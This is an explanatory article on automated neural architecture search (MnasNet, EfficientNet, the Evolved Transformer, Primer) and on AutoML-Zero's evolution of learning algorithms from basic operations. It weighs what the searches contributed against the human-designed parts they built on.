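Doubling the time multiplies the reward by 0.95, so a network that takes twice as long needs about 5% higher accuracy to get the same reward (73.5% instead of 70%, for example). The resulting network, MnasNet, scored 75.2% in 78 milliseconds. MobileNetV2, the leading human design of 2018, scored 72.0% in 75 milliseconds, and an enlarged version scored 74.7% in 143 milliseconds. ShuffleNetV2, also designed by humans, reached 75.4% but used almost twice as many operations as MnasNet.

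MnasNet's ancestry is unusually direct. The search took MobileNetV2 as its reference: each stage of the network could have one layer more or fewer than MobileNetV2, and 0.75, 1 or 1.25 times as many filters. Mark Sandler and Andrew Howard, who had helped design MobileNetV2, were on the team. Two of the available parts were recent human inventions:

- The inverted bottleneck, from MobileNetV2, expands a few feature maps into many, filters each one separately and compresses the result back to a few. A skip connection joins the narrow ends.
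- Squeeze-and-excitation, from the 2017 network of that name, averages each feature map to a single number, feeds these numbers through a tiny network and uses the outputs to strengthen or weaken whole maps.

Tan and colleagues repeated the search without squeeze-and-excitation and got 74.5% accuracy in 77 milliseconds. Squeeze-and-excitation therefore explains about 0.7 of the 3.2 points by which MnasNet beat MobileNetV2. The other 2.5 come from the arrangement of the layers and any differences in training. Earlier searches repeated the same cell throughout the network, while this one could choose a different layer type, filter size and width for each stage. People could have tuned all of these by hand, but it would have been slow because there are about 10¹³ combinations.

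A year later, *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) searched the same space but allowed more operations per image. The resulting network, EfficientNet-B0, scored 77.1%, slightly above ResNet-50, with a tenth of the operations. Tan and Le then enlarged it using a rule they had designed themselves. Each step multiplies the depth by 1.2, the number of filters by 1.1 and the image's height and width by 1.15. The number of operations is proportional to the depth and to the squares of the other two, so each step multiplies it by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.9.

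The largest version, EfficientNet-B7, matched the ImageNet record of 84.3% with 66 million weights, compared with the earlier record holder's 557 million. A footnote by Real and colleagues makes clear that the earlier network was an enlarged AmoebaNet, so the headline 8.4-fold reduction in weights compares one searched design with another. The fair comparison with a human design is with the squeeze-and-excitation network, which scored 82.7% with 42 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-B4 scored 82.9% with 4.2 billion.

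Tan and Le credit this tenfold saving to better architectures, better scaling and better training settings together. Their tables allow a rough estimate of how much came from the search. When they applied the same scaling rule to the human-designed MobileNetV2, it reached 77.4% accuracy with 1.3 billion operations. EfficientNet-B0 came within 0.3 points of that with 0.39 billion. This suggests that the searched network needed about a third as many operations as the human-designed one, though some of that saving may come from squeeze-and-excitation and newer training techniques. The advantage on large models did not last. In 2021, Irwan Bello and colleagues updated the human-designed ResNet with better training and scaling, and it matched EfficientNet's accuracy while running 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's chips.

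### Changing the Transformer

By 2019 the leading design for language was the Transformer, which a team at Google had published in 2017. It stacks many copies of a block whose two main parts are an attention layer and a small two-layer network, called the feed-forward layer, that processes each word separately. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) searched for a better block. Its search space included the Transformer, and the search started from a population of copies of it.

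With the computing budget used, the search needed this head start to beat the Transformer. So and colleagues searched a space of about 10¹¹⁵ designs, running the search three times from the Transformer and three times from random designs, with the same budget. The best networks from the seeded runs had an average perplexity of 4.50 on a translation task (lower is better), compared with 4.75 for the Transformer itself and 5.23 for the unseeded runs.

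The Evolved Transformer, the search's final design, scored 29.8 BLEU on English-to-German translation in 2019, against 29.7 for the best earlier system, which people had designed. That margin is weak evidence of an improvement, because So and colleagues picked the best of three runs and repeated runs typically differ by about 0.1. In their more informative side-by-side tests, the Evolved Transformer averaged 29.5 and the Transformer 29.2 at around 220 million weights. The gap was wider at 7 million weights, 22.0 against 21.3.

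The second half of each evolved block is almost identical to the Transformer. The first half has parallel branches with wide separable convolutions, along with gated linear units, which multiply one weighted sum by a gate computed from another. Researchers had already published gated linear units in 2017, and QANet, a reading-comprehension network, had combined separable convolutions with attention in 2018. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google retested dozens of changes to the Transformer, including the Evolved Transformer, in a single code base and found that most brought no meaningful improvement.

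David So's next search, described in *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021), used evolution to edit the Transformer's program line by line, with lower-level operations such as addition, logarithm and matrix multiplication. Attention was a subprogram rather than a single operation, so mutations could change its parts. Once again the search had to start from the Transformer, since 78% of random programs of the same length broke down within five minutes of training.

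Two of the evolved changes account for most of the gain. The first squares the output of the ReLU in the feed-forward layer, so the hidden values (1.5, 0) from the tiny network in the first section would become (2.25, 0). The second changes the attention layer, which computes a query, a key and a value for each word. The relevance scores come from matching one word's query to another word's key, and the values are the lists that the layer averages. Primer adds a small convolution after each of these three, which mixes a word's query, key and value with those of the two words before it, keeping the three kinds separate.

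So and colleagues identified precedents for both changes. Researchers had studied powers of the ReLU before, but the team knew of no earlier demonstration that they help in Transformers. The squared ReLU is also a special case of a known gated unit, ReGLU, which computes $Ux \odot \max(Vx, 0)$. If the weight tables $U$ and $V$ are the same, this equals $\max(Ux, 0)^2$. Transformers with convolutions existed too, though apparently none with one after each query, key and value projection. Both changes are variants of existing ideas, but less obvious ones than a new wiring of familiar layers.

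In 2021, a Primer with 500 million weights reached the quality of T5, Google's standard Transformer at the time, with 4.2 times less training compute. At 1.9 billion weights, Primer needed a third of a plain Transformer's compute. Some of this reduction was available without a search, because people had already published other improvements to the plain Transformer, including gated units.

People also did much of the selection. After the search ended, So and colleagues tested evolution's changes one by one in two code bases and recommended only the two that helped reliably. One of the others multiplied hidden values by −1.12, with no meaningful effect. Another made queries and keys share some of their weights, which generally hurt performance.

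### What each search added

The table separates what people supplied from what the program contributed.

| Searched design | Published human parts | What the search added |
|---|---|---|
| MUT1 (2015) | GRU (2014) | a gate that ignores the previous state |
| Zoph and Le's image network (2016) | convolutions; concatenated skip connections, as in DenseNet (2016) | a choice of which layers to connect, and filter shapes |
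| Zoph and Le's recurrent cell (2016) | LSTM memory (1997) | a new formula of sums and products |
| NASNet, AmoebaNet (2017–18) | parallel branches (2015); separable convolutions | the wiring inside a cell |
| MnasNet, EfficientNet-B0 (2018–19) | squeeze-and-excitation (2017); inverted bottleneck (2018) | a suitable layer type and size for each stage |
| Evolved Transformer (2019) | Transformer, gated linear units (2017) | a branched first half with wide convolutions |
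| Primer (2021) | Transformer (2017); powers of the ReLU; convolutions | squaring in the feed-forward layer, and where to put the convolutions |

*Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) says that NAS can find the best combination of existing units but "can not invent new techniques". That is accurate for the convolutional searches, whose search spaces contained no way to write a new operation. But it understates what Primer's search did, because squared ReLU was not a predefined option there and the search had to assemble it from simpler operations.

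### The Vision Transformer

While programs were refining convolutional cells, people made a bigger change to image recognition by dropping the convolutions. In October 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google published the Vision Transformer. It cuts a photograph into patches of, for example, 16 × 16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers and feeds the lists to a nearly standard Transformer, as if the patches were words in a sentence. After training on about 300 million labelled photographs, the largest version scored 88.6% on ImageNet. The best ResNet trained on the same data scored 87.5%. A greatly enlarged EfficientNet scored about 88.5% but took roughly five times as much compute to train.

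No search in the NASNet space could have returned this design, because attention was not among the 13 operations that Zoph and colleagues had taken from the literature on convolutional networks. The Transformer had appeared in June 2017, a month before the NASNet paper. MnasNet's space did include squeeze-and-excitation, which some people describe as a form of attention, but it only scales whole feature maps and cannot compare one part of an image with another.

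Adding attention to the list of operations would probably not have been enough for the searches to find a pure attention network, because they scored candidates after brief training on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. With ImageNet as its only training data, the Vision Transformer scored a few points below ResNets of similar size, and it pulled ahead only with far more data. A pure attention network would therefore have scored poorly on the searches' proxy tasks and been discarded.

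By the grades used here, the Vision Transformer is a variant, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues deliberately changed the Transformer as little as they could. They carried a design from one field to another and tested it at a scale where it had a chance to work. Many automated searches over vision Transformers followed, such as AutoFormer in 2021, which combines a one-shot method with evolution. White and colleagues, who describe these searches, note that searches over Transformers use a much wider variety of search spaces than searches over convolutional networks did, and that no type of space has yet proved best.

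### Which results lasted

The mobile networks stayed in practical use the longest. Google designed MobileNetV3 (2019) by combining a search like MnasNet's with manual changes, and used a search again to arrange the blocks of MobileNetV4 (2024). Gemma 3n, a language model for phones that Google released in 2025, processes images with a successor to MobileNetV4 built from the same blocks. People did much of the design work for all of these, but companies still use programs to choose layer sizes for a particular chip.

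Squared ReLU spread more slowly. Nvidia used it in Nemotron-4 340B (2024), a large language model, and in the Nemotron-H models of 2025. It is also in nanochat, the small language model whose training code Andrej Karpathy later gave to a research agent. Most other well-known open models, including the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, use SwiGLU, a gated unit that Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020. In their own tests, So and colleagues, including Shazeer, had found squared ReLU slightly better than such units, so either the advantage is small or it depends on the setting.

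Primer's other change, a short convolution applied to queries, keys and values, is harder to trace. Several recent designs do the same, including Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in October 2025. But similar convolutions were also common in state-space models, a separate family of human-designed sequence networks, so the resemblance alone does not show that the idea came from Primer.

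### Architecture search in 2025 and 2026

Training thousands of large language models from scratch to compare their designs would cost far too much. Some recent searches therefore start from a model that someone has already trained. In August 2025, Yuxian Gu and colleagues at Nvidia published Jet-Nemotron, which modifies a trained Qwen model. They froze the feed-forward layers and searched only over the attention layers, in four steps:

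1. A program worked out which layers most needed full attention, and kept it in only a few of them.
2. The researchers compared existing forms of linear attention for the other layers. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size instead of storing every earlier word, which makes it faster on long texts.
3. They designed a new linear attention block by hand, starting from the best existing one.
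4. A program tuned the block's dimensions for speed on real hardware.

The resulting 2-billion-weight model matched or beat open models of similar size on a range of tests and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast. People invented the block, and the searches decided where to put the blocks and how large to make them.

Nvidia's Puzzle method works on a larger scale. For each layer of a trained model, it considers replacements that need less compute, such as a narrower feed-forward layer or no attention at all, and a solver picks the combination that loses the least quality at a given speed. In 2025, Nvidia used it to reduce Meta's Llama 3.1 from 405 billion weights to 253 billion, producing Nemotron Ultra. The search mostly removes parts of the model, so there is little room for it to find a new mechanism.

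Liquid AI, a company founded by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has stayed closer to the original aim of designing a network from scratch. Its STAR system, from November 2024, treats attention, convolutions and recurrent layers as members of one mathematical family and evolves combinations of them for quality, size and memory use. In July 2025 the company released LFM2, a family of small language models for phones and laptops whose design came from a search that included measurements on a phone chip. The smaller models have ten blocks with short gated convolutions and six with attention. Both kinds of block were already familiar, and the design is simpler than the search space allowed.

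The leading models show less sign of searched designs. The technical reports on DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and Kimi K2 (July 2025), two influential Chinese models with downloadable weights, describe architectures that people designed, using experiments to set the sizes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the full architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether a program chose any part of them.

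## How does AutoML-Zero evolve a learning algorithm from basic arithmetic?

AutoML-Zero starts with no layers, no gradients and no training method, so everything a candidate needs has to evolve as computer code.

### The program format

A program works on a small memory. Addresses beginning with s hold single numbers (scalars), those with v hold vectors, and those with m hold matrices. If each training example has $F$ numbers, every vector has $F$ entries and every matrix is $F \times F$. In the main image experiments of Real and colleagues, a program had 8 scalar, 14 vector and 3 matrix addresses.

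The code is split into three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict computes an answer, and Learn adjusts the memory after seeing the correct answer. A fixed outer loop runs them:

1. Set the whole memory to zero and run Setup once.
2. For each training example, write the input to v0 and run Predict. Then write the correct answer to s0 and run Learn.
3. For each validation example, write the input to v0, run Predict only, and compare the number in s1 with the correct answer.

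Only these three addresses have a fixed meaning. Predict runs before the answer is written to s0, so it cannot copy the answer. For yes-or-no tasks, the loop also converts s1 into a probability between 0 and 1. The procedure runs on several tasks, and the program's score is the median result.

Six lines are enough for a program that learns a weighted sum:

```
Setup:    s2 = 0.1
Predict:  s1 = dot(v0, v1)
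Learn:    s3 = s0 - s1
          s3 = s2 * s3
          v2 = s3 * v0
          v1 = v1 + v2
```

Here v1 holds the weights and s2 the learning rate. Suppose the input is (1, 2) and the correct answer is 1. The weights start at zero, so the first prediction is 0 and the error is 1. Learn multiplies the error by the learning rate, 0.1, and then by the input, which gives (0.1, 0.2), and adds the result to the weights. The next prediction for the same input is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5. This way of updating the weights is the delta rule, which Chalmers's search found in 1990 by adjusting the coefficients of a fixed formula. AutoML-Zero has to find the formula too, along with the Predict line that uses the weights.

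### The 65 operations

Each line applies one op from a list of 65. To avoid favouring known algorithms, Real and colleagues imagined a typical school curriculum up to, but not including, calculus, and took their ops from that:

| School subject | Examples of ops |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers |
| Trigonometry | sine, cosine, tangent and their inverses |
| Pre-calculus | exponential, logarithm, step function |
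| Linear algebra | add two vectors, multiply a matrix by a vector, outer product |
| Probability and statistics | mean, standard deviation, random numbers |

The step function returns 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one. The outer product, which is more advanced than most school mathematics, fills a matrix by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another.

The list has no operation for taking derivatives, so any code that computes a gradient must evolve. It has no ReLU either, but a program can build one by comparing a vector with another that is still all zeros and keeping the larger value for each entry.

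In the main image experiments, Setup could only write constants and random numbers, while Predict and Learn could each use 58 of the ops. Setup and Predict could each have up to 21 lines, and Learn could have up to 45. With 14 vector addresses, there are 14³ = 2,744 ways to write a single instruction that adds two vectors and stores the result.

### Mutating the code

AutoML-Zero uses regularised evolution, the same search method that found AmoebaNet. A population usually has 100 to 1,000 programs, and each parent is the best of 10 drawn at random. In the main experiments, every program starts out blank, so it leaves s1 at zero and gives the same answer to every input.

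One child in ten is an exact copy of its parent. The others undergo one of three mutations, each equally likely:

- inserting a random line or removing an existing one
- replacing every line of one function with random code
- changing one argument of one line, such as an address or a constant.

The search is twice as likely to remove an instruction as to insert one, which keeps programs from growing needlessly. To change a constant, it multiplies the constant by a random number between 0.5 and 2, and flips its sign 10% of the time.

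These mutations have uneven effects. In the six-line program, changing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.15 only makes it learn faster. Changing the last line to write to v3 instead of v1 leaves the weights at zero forever. A new line that writes to an address no other line reads has no effect, though a later mutation may put it to use.

In their entry for the Humies, a prize for evolutionary computation, Real and colleagues classify the method as linear genetic programming, meaning it evolves a list of instructions. In 1994, Bengio and colleagues instead evolved learning rules as trees, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, for a network of four neurons. Researchers still search for the learning rule alone, as in *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (2026). Other projects have replaced the random edits. *RecRSI* (2026) traces a line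 of work from AutoML-Zero to FunSearch, which uses a language model to write the candidate programs.

### Testing a trillion programs

Blind mutation needs an enormous number of attempts. According to the prize entry by Real and colleagues, a single experiment evaluated a trillion programs, each of which had to be trained on data. Their code could process 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on one processor core, so one core would need between 3 and 16 years to process a trillion.

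Real and colleagues first reduced the computation by using small proxy tasks. They multiplied the 3,072 numbers in each CIFAR-10 image by a random matrix to reduce them to between 8 and 256. They also reduced the ten classes to two, so a task might be to tell cats from ships. With 16 numbers per image, a weight matrix has 256 entries, compared with 9.4 million at full size. The ten classes form 45 pairs, and 100 random matrices for each pair gave 4,500 tasks. The search used tasks from 36 of the pairs, and the researchers used tasks from the other nine to choose among the winning programs.

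The second device detects programs that do the same thing. Before a full evaluation, the search runs each program for 10 training steps and 10 validation steps on a fixed set of examples. It turns the 20 predictions into a short fingerprint and looks it up in a table of 100,000 earlier results. If the fingerprint is there, the search reuses the old score. The duplicate still joins the population, because two programs that behave identically now may differ after their next mutation.

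This made the search four times as fast. The figure also gives an idea of how often evolution repeats itself. Suppose a fingerprint takes $n$ steps, a full evaluation takes $N$, and a share $h$ of programs are already in the table. The cost relative to a search without the table is then

$$\frac{n}{N} + (1 - h)$$

With $n$ = 20 and $N$ = 8,000, a fourfold speed-up requires $h$ to be about 0.75, so roughly three quarters of the programs must have been repeats.

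*Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (Gillard, Jonany and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by much of the same team, tested the technique on AutoML-Zero and other searches. More than half of the candidates were repeats in every experiment, and the searches ran 2 to 10 times as fast. Gillard and colleagues also criticise the 2020 test for not controlling for overfitting. A program can score well only because it happens to suit the tasks used in the search, so they tested the winners on new data, and the improvement remained.

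The third device, early rejection, came from the search for the Evolved Transformer. AutoML-Zero stops training a program if its accuracy is below a hurdle that only about the top quarter of the distinct scores in the current population clear. Real and colleagues report that this raised throughput fivefold, but also that it saved 75% of the computation, which would make the increase fourfold. The search also drops any program that produces infinite or undefined numbers, makes an error above 100 on a training example, or takes more than four times as long as a plain neural network.

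The larger experiments ran on 1,000 to 10,000 processor cores, typically for five days. Each core evolved its own population and regularly sent 50 programs to a central server, which returned 50 drawn at random from all the populations. This exchange, which Real and colleagues call migration, lets a good program found on one core spread to the others. In the image experiments, half the cores worked on handwritten digits instead of photographs, to make the programs more diverse.

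Real and colleagues added the devices one at a time to measure what each contributed, with 30 runs per version on 1,000 cores. For this test they allowed only the operations needed for a simple neural network. A plain network trained by gradient descent scored 75.0% on the same kind of task.

| Search method | Average accuracy of the best program | Runs that beat the plain network |
|---|---|---|
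| Regularised evolution alone | 70.3% | 0% |
| + migration | 70.7% | 0% |
| + detection of equivalent programs | 72.4% | 13% |
| + handwritten digits on half of the cores | 72.9% | 27% |
| + early rejection | 73.8% | 53% |

The percentages in the last column are rough, since 13% is only 4 runs out of 30. Computing power mattered at least as much as the devices. With all the devices on, 10% of runs using 100 cores beat the network, and none using 10 cores did.

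Esteban Real and others at Google later tried to avoid some evaluations. In *Guided Evolution with Binary Discriminators for ML Program Search* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2024), they trained a neural network during the search to guess which of two programs is better without running either. This made a search for optimisers, the rules that update a network's weights, 3.7 times as fast.

### How rare are working programs?

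Real and colleagues used random search to measure how common good programs were in the search space. They generated simple regression tasks in which each input $x$ had eight random numbers. The correct answer was a weighted sum, $u \cdot x$, in the linear tasks and $u \cdot x + a$ in the affine tasks. The weights $u$ and the constant $a$ differed from task to task, so a program had to learn them. A program counted as acceptable if its error was lower than that of a hand-written reference program. For each type of task, they searched either for the whole program or only for its Learn function.

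They then gave evolution the same total number of programs, split into small runs of 10,000. To avoid counting copies, they counted at most one success per run, which biases the comparison against evolution. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

| What the search had to find | Acceptable programs in random search | Success rate of evolution relative to random search | Programs evolution needed per success |
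|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Learn only | 1 in 10⁶ | 2.9 times | about 340,000 |
| Linear, whole program | 1 in 10⁷ | 5.6 times | about 1.8 million |
| Affine, Learn only | 1 in 10⁹ | 150 times | about 6.7 million |
| Affine, whole program | 1 in 10¹² | 23,000 times | about 43 million |

Acceptable programs are a million times rarer in the bottom row of the table than in the top row, but evolution needs only about 130 times as many attempts. In their blog post, Real and colleagues wrote that evolution can be "tens of thousands of times faster" than random search. That is true of the hardest task in the table, but on linear regression evolution was less than six times as fast.

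Evolution has an advantage over random search because it can build on partial solutions, as the step from linear to affine tasks shows. To handle the constant in affine tasks, the six-line program above needs two more lines, one in Predict that adds a number to the prediction and one in Learn that adjusts that number. Random search has to get all eight lines right at once, and its success rate falls by a factor of 100,000. Evolution can find the linear part first because it is useful by itself. With the random numbers used in these tasks, a program that always predicts zero has an average squared error of 9, and a good linear program reduces this to roughly 1. Tournaments therefore favour the linear program, and its descendants need only the two missing lines. Whole-program evolution needed about 24 times as many attempts for affine tasks as for linear ones.

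These densities come from a much smaller space than the full 65-op space. Real and colleagues allowed only the ops that a known solution needs and fixed each function at the length of that solution, because random search would otherwise have found nothing. In the full space, acceptable programs must be far rarer than one in 10⁷ even for linear regression. On nonlinear tasks, random search failed even with such restrictions.

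### The evolved neural network, line by line

For the nonlinear tasks, Real and colleagues generated the correct answers with random two-layer networks, which they called teachers. When the search used a single teacher, evolution produced a program that contained the teacher's formula, with its weights as constants in the code. With up to 100 teachers with different weights, no set of constants could fit every task, so a good program had to learn.

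The cores in this run differed in how thoroughly they tested programs. A quarter of them used one task with 100 training examples, while another quarter used 100 tasks with 100,000 examples each. Migration between the groups let programs from the quick tests go on to the demanding ones.

The best program starts with tiny random weights in the first layer, small random weights in the second, and a learning rate of 4.1. The example below uses simpler numbers. The input v0 is (1, 2) and the correct answer s0 is 1. The first-layer weights m1 have the rows (0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5), the second-layer weights v4 are (1, 1), and the learning rate s3 is 0.1.

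| Line | Code | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 1 | `v6 = dot(m1, v0)` | applies the first layer | (0.5, −1) |
| Predict 2 | `v7 = maximum(0, v6)` | applies ReLU | (0.5, 0) |
| Predict 3 | `s1 = dot(v7, v4)` | applies the second layer | 0.5 |
| Learn 1 | `v3 = heaviside(v6, 1.0)` | marks the active hidden values | (1, 0) |
| Learn 2 | `s1 = s0 - s1` | computes the error | 0.5 |
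| Learn 3 | `s2 = s1 * s3` | multiplies it by the learning rate | 0.05 |
| Learn 4 | `v2 = s2 * v3` | keeps it only for active values | (0.05, 0) |
| Learn 5 | `v3 = v2 * v4` | passes it back through the second layer | (0.05, 0) |
| Learn 6 | `m0 = outer(v3, v0)` | multiplies it by the input | rows (0.05, 0.1) and (0, 0) |
| Learn 7 | `m1 = m1 + m0` | updates the first layer | rows (0.55, 0.1) and (0, −0.5) |
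| Learn 8 | `v4 = v2 + v4` | updates the second layer | (1.05, 1) |

The op `heaviside` is the step function, and its second argument is the value it returns when the input is zero. With the updated weights, the first hidden value is 0.55 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.75 and the second is still 0. The new prediction is 0.75 × 1.05 = 0.7875, much closer to the correct answer of 1.

In the notation of the first section, backpropagation adds $\eta\, e\,(v \odot g)\,x^{\top}$ to the first-layer weights and $\eta\, e\, h$ to the second-layer weights $v$. Here $e$ is the error, $h$ holds the hidden values after ReLU, and $g$ has a one for each active value and a zero for each inactive one. Learn 4 to 7 carry out the first-layer update exactly. Learn 5 also reads the second-layer weights before Learn 8 changes them, as backpropagation requires.

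A small change to one weight confirms the result. Raising the first weight of the first layer from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the prediction to 0.51 and lowers half the squared error from 0.125 to about 0.120. The slope is therefore about −0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the correct step is 0.05, which matches the table.

The second-layer update approximates gradient descent because it uses $g$ in place of $h$. This treats every active hidden value as 1, so the program adds 0.05 to the first weight, while gradient descent would add 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The step is too large for hidden values below 1 and too small for those above it. Gradient descent would have raised the prediction to about 0.77.

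The approximation still works because ReLU never produces a negative number. Changing $v$ by $\eta\, e\, g$ changes the prediction by $\eta\, e$ times the sum of the active hidden values, and this sum cannot be negative. The update therefore never moves the prediction in the wrong direction, though too large a learning rate can make it overshoot. The program does lose information about how much each hidden value contributed, since values of 0.1 and 10 lead to the same change in their weights.

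On the teacher tasks this loss does little harm, because some set of weights reproduces the teacher perfectly. With those weights the error is zero on every example, so both rules stop changing them. On noisy data no weights fit perfectly, and the two rules would generally settle on different weights.

The shortcut also saves a line. The program computes v2 once and uses it for both layers, while exact backpropagation needs a separate multiplication by the hidden values, which brings it to nine lines. Real and colleagues had fixed the length of Learn at nine lines for this run, so the exact rule would also have fit.

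## What did AutoML-Zero rediscover, and how much had its designers built in?

The teacher tasks had a known solution because people had generated the answers with two-layer networks. Real and colleagues also ran evolution 20 times on CIFAR-10 photographs to see what it would produce without a known solution. The best program combined four techniques, and people had already published versions of all four.

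### The CIFAR-10 runs

Each run used about 137 core-years of computing. In 13 of the 20 runs, the winning program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used.

According to the blog post by Real and colleagues, the first useful programs were linear models with fixed weights. Gradient descent came next, with errors that later mutations fixed. ReLU appeared along the way, but the final program doesn't use it and multiplies inputs together instead.

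For the final test, Real and colleagues applied the best of the 20 programs to full-size images with 3,072 numbers each, 12 times the largest size used in the search. They retuned the program's constants and gave two human designs the same total computing budget for tuning. All scores are for two-class tasks.

| Dataset | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
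| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

The lead of 1.84 points on CIFAR-10 is too large to be training noise, since repeated runs differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. The program also scored higher on three datasets not used in the search, though only narrowly on Fashion-MNIST.

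Guessing would score 50% on these two-class tasks, so the figures are not comparable with the accuracies of over 97% that networks found by architecture search reached on CIFAR-10 with all ten classes. *Beyond Neural Architecture Search*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that AutoML-Zero "regularly" produced models with 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but that figure belongs to the single best program on two-class tasks.

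### Four techniques in the best program

The program has one matrix of weights, $W$. It computes an output $o$ from the input $x$ and a random vector $u$:

$$o = a^{\top} W b, \qquad a = x + u, \qquad b = x - u$$

The outer loop turns $o$ into a probability $y$. The program then compares $y$ with the correct answer $y^*$ and updates its weights. As Real and colleagues describe it, the update is

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,\frac{g}{|g|}, \qquad g = (y^* - y)\,a\,b^{\top}$$

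For validation, it replaces $W$ with the sum of the weight matrices from all training steps, $W' = \sum_t W_t$.

The first technique is the bilinear form $a^{\top} W b$. With two inputs and no noise, it equals $w_{11}x_1^2 + (w_{12}+w_{21})x_1x_2 + w_{22}x_2^2$, so the program can weigh combinations of inputs as well as single ones. Real and colleagues cite as the precedent a 2020 paper by Siddhant Jayakumar and others, published a year after their own searches. But statisticians have used quadratic formulas of this kind to separate classes since the 1940s.

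The second is the noise $u$. Real and colleagues suspect that it keeps the program from fitting its training examples too closely, a use of noise described in the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. The noise may also let the program distinguish $x$ from $-x$. Without it, the program would give the same answer for both, because the two minus signs cancel. The evolved noise is always positive, between 0.0024 and 0.67, so it does not average to zero, and multiplying out the formula gives extra terms that change sign with $x$.

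The third technique, the normalised gradient, keeps the direction of the gradient but fixes its length. Elad Hazan, Kfir Levy and Shai Shalev-Shwartz analysed it in 2015. The evolved code differs slightly from the formula above, because it divides by a length that leaves out the error $y^* - y$. A badly wrong prediction therefore still causes a larger update than a nearly right one. The evolved rule is closer to the normalised least-mean-squares rule from the 1960s, which divides each update by the squared length of the input.

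The fourth is the accumulation of weights. Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky published weight averaging in 1992, and Michael Collins used it for the averaged perceptron, a simple classifier, in 2002. In the evolved program, the last line of Predict puts the accumulated weights in place. During training, Learn immediately overwrites them with the current ones, but Learn does not run during validation, so the accumulated weights stay.

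To measure what each technique contributed, Real and colleagues removed them one at a time and retuned the program:

| Technique removed | Loss in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Accumulated weights | 4.11 |
| Bilinear form | 1.46 |
| Normalised gradient | 1.20 |
| Input noise | 0.16 |

The noise made little difference. Accumulating the weights improved the program's result by more than twice its lead over the two-layer network, and the description of that network mentions only gradient descent, not weight averaging. The comparison therefore shows that evolution found useful techniques, but not that its program would beat a network that used the same ones.

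Real and colleagues did not present these techniques as new. In their prize entry, they chose the criterion for results that match an earlier achievement in the field, and listed the four techniques along with linear regression and gradient descent.

### Changing the task

In a second set of experiments, Real and colleagues changed the task and looked for techniques that evolved in response. To save computation, they started from the evolved two-layer network instead of empty programs. They ran each experiment 30 times, along with 30 control runs on a different version of the task.

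| Task | Control | Technique that evolved | Runs with it | Control runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 examples, 100 passes | 800 examples, 100 passes | noisy ReLU | 8 | 0 |
| 800 examples, 10 passes | 800 examples, 100 passes | decaying learning rate | 30 | 3 |
| ten classes | two classes | learning rate from mean weight | 24 | 0 |

A noisy ReLU computes $\max(0, Wx + n)$, where $n$ is random. Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton had published one in 2010, and Real and colleagues also compare it to dropout. Noise makes it harder for a network to memorise a small set of examples, so it makes sense that a noisy ReLU appeared in the first experiment.

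The evidence that scarce data caused it is weaker than it looks. Real and colleagues give a p-value below 0.0005 for the difference between 8 and 0 runs, but Fisher's exact test gives about 0.005. The control programs saw ten times as many different examples, but they also trained for 80,000 steps instead of 8,000. Training on 800 examples for 10 passes would have kept the number of steps the same.

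The decaying learning rate is the most reliable result, appearing in 30 runs, against 3 of the comparison runs. Large steps help early in training and small ones help later, so a program with little training time benefits from shrinking its steps as it goes. The idea dates back at least to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro's work in 1951.

One evolved program starts with a learning rate of 0.37 and replaces it with its arctangent after every example. Real and colleagues call the resulting curve nearly exponential, but it falls much more slowly than that. For a small rate $s$, $\arctan(s) \approx s - s^3/3$, which leads to

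$$s_n \approx \sqrt{\frac{3}{2n}}$$

after many steps $n$. The rate is about 0.12 after 100 steps and 0.014 after 8,000. People already used learning rates that fall with the square root of the number of steps. One example is *Adafactor* (2018), which introduced an optimiser for large networks and followed the schedule of the original Transformer. The arctangent is an unusual way to write a familiar schedule.

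### A learning rate taken from the weights

When the task had ten classes, evolution usually set the learning rate $\alpha$ from the mean of a weight matrix with $n$ entries:

$$\alpha = \sin\left(\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\right|\right)$$

This rule is the first section's candidate for a new mechanism. Real and colleagues could not explain it, but two previously published methods had also set the step size from the weights.

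You, Gitman and Ginsburg (2017), in *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks*, gave each layer $l$ its own learning rate:

$$\lambda^l = \eta\,\frac{\lVert w^l \rVert}{\lVert \nabla L(w^l) \rVert}$$

LARS scales each layer's update by the length of the layer's weight vector divided by the length of its gradient, so each update is a fixed fraction of the size of the weights. In one network, this ratio ranged from 5.76 in the first convolutional layer to 1,345 in a later layer, so a learning rate that suited one layer could be far too large for another. With LARS, AlexNet trained on 8,000 images at a time reached 58.2% accuracy, up from 44.8%. According to *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), the idea also influenced later optimisers for large Transformers, especially LAMB.

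*Adafactor* is closer to the evolved rule because it multiplies the step size directly by the typical size of the weights (their root mean square). Its acknowledgements credit Geoffrey Hinton with a rule of thumb that updates should be about a hundredth to a thousandth the size of the weights.

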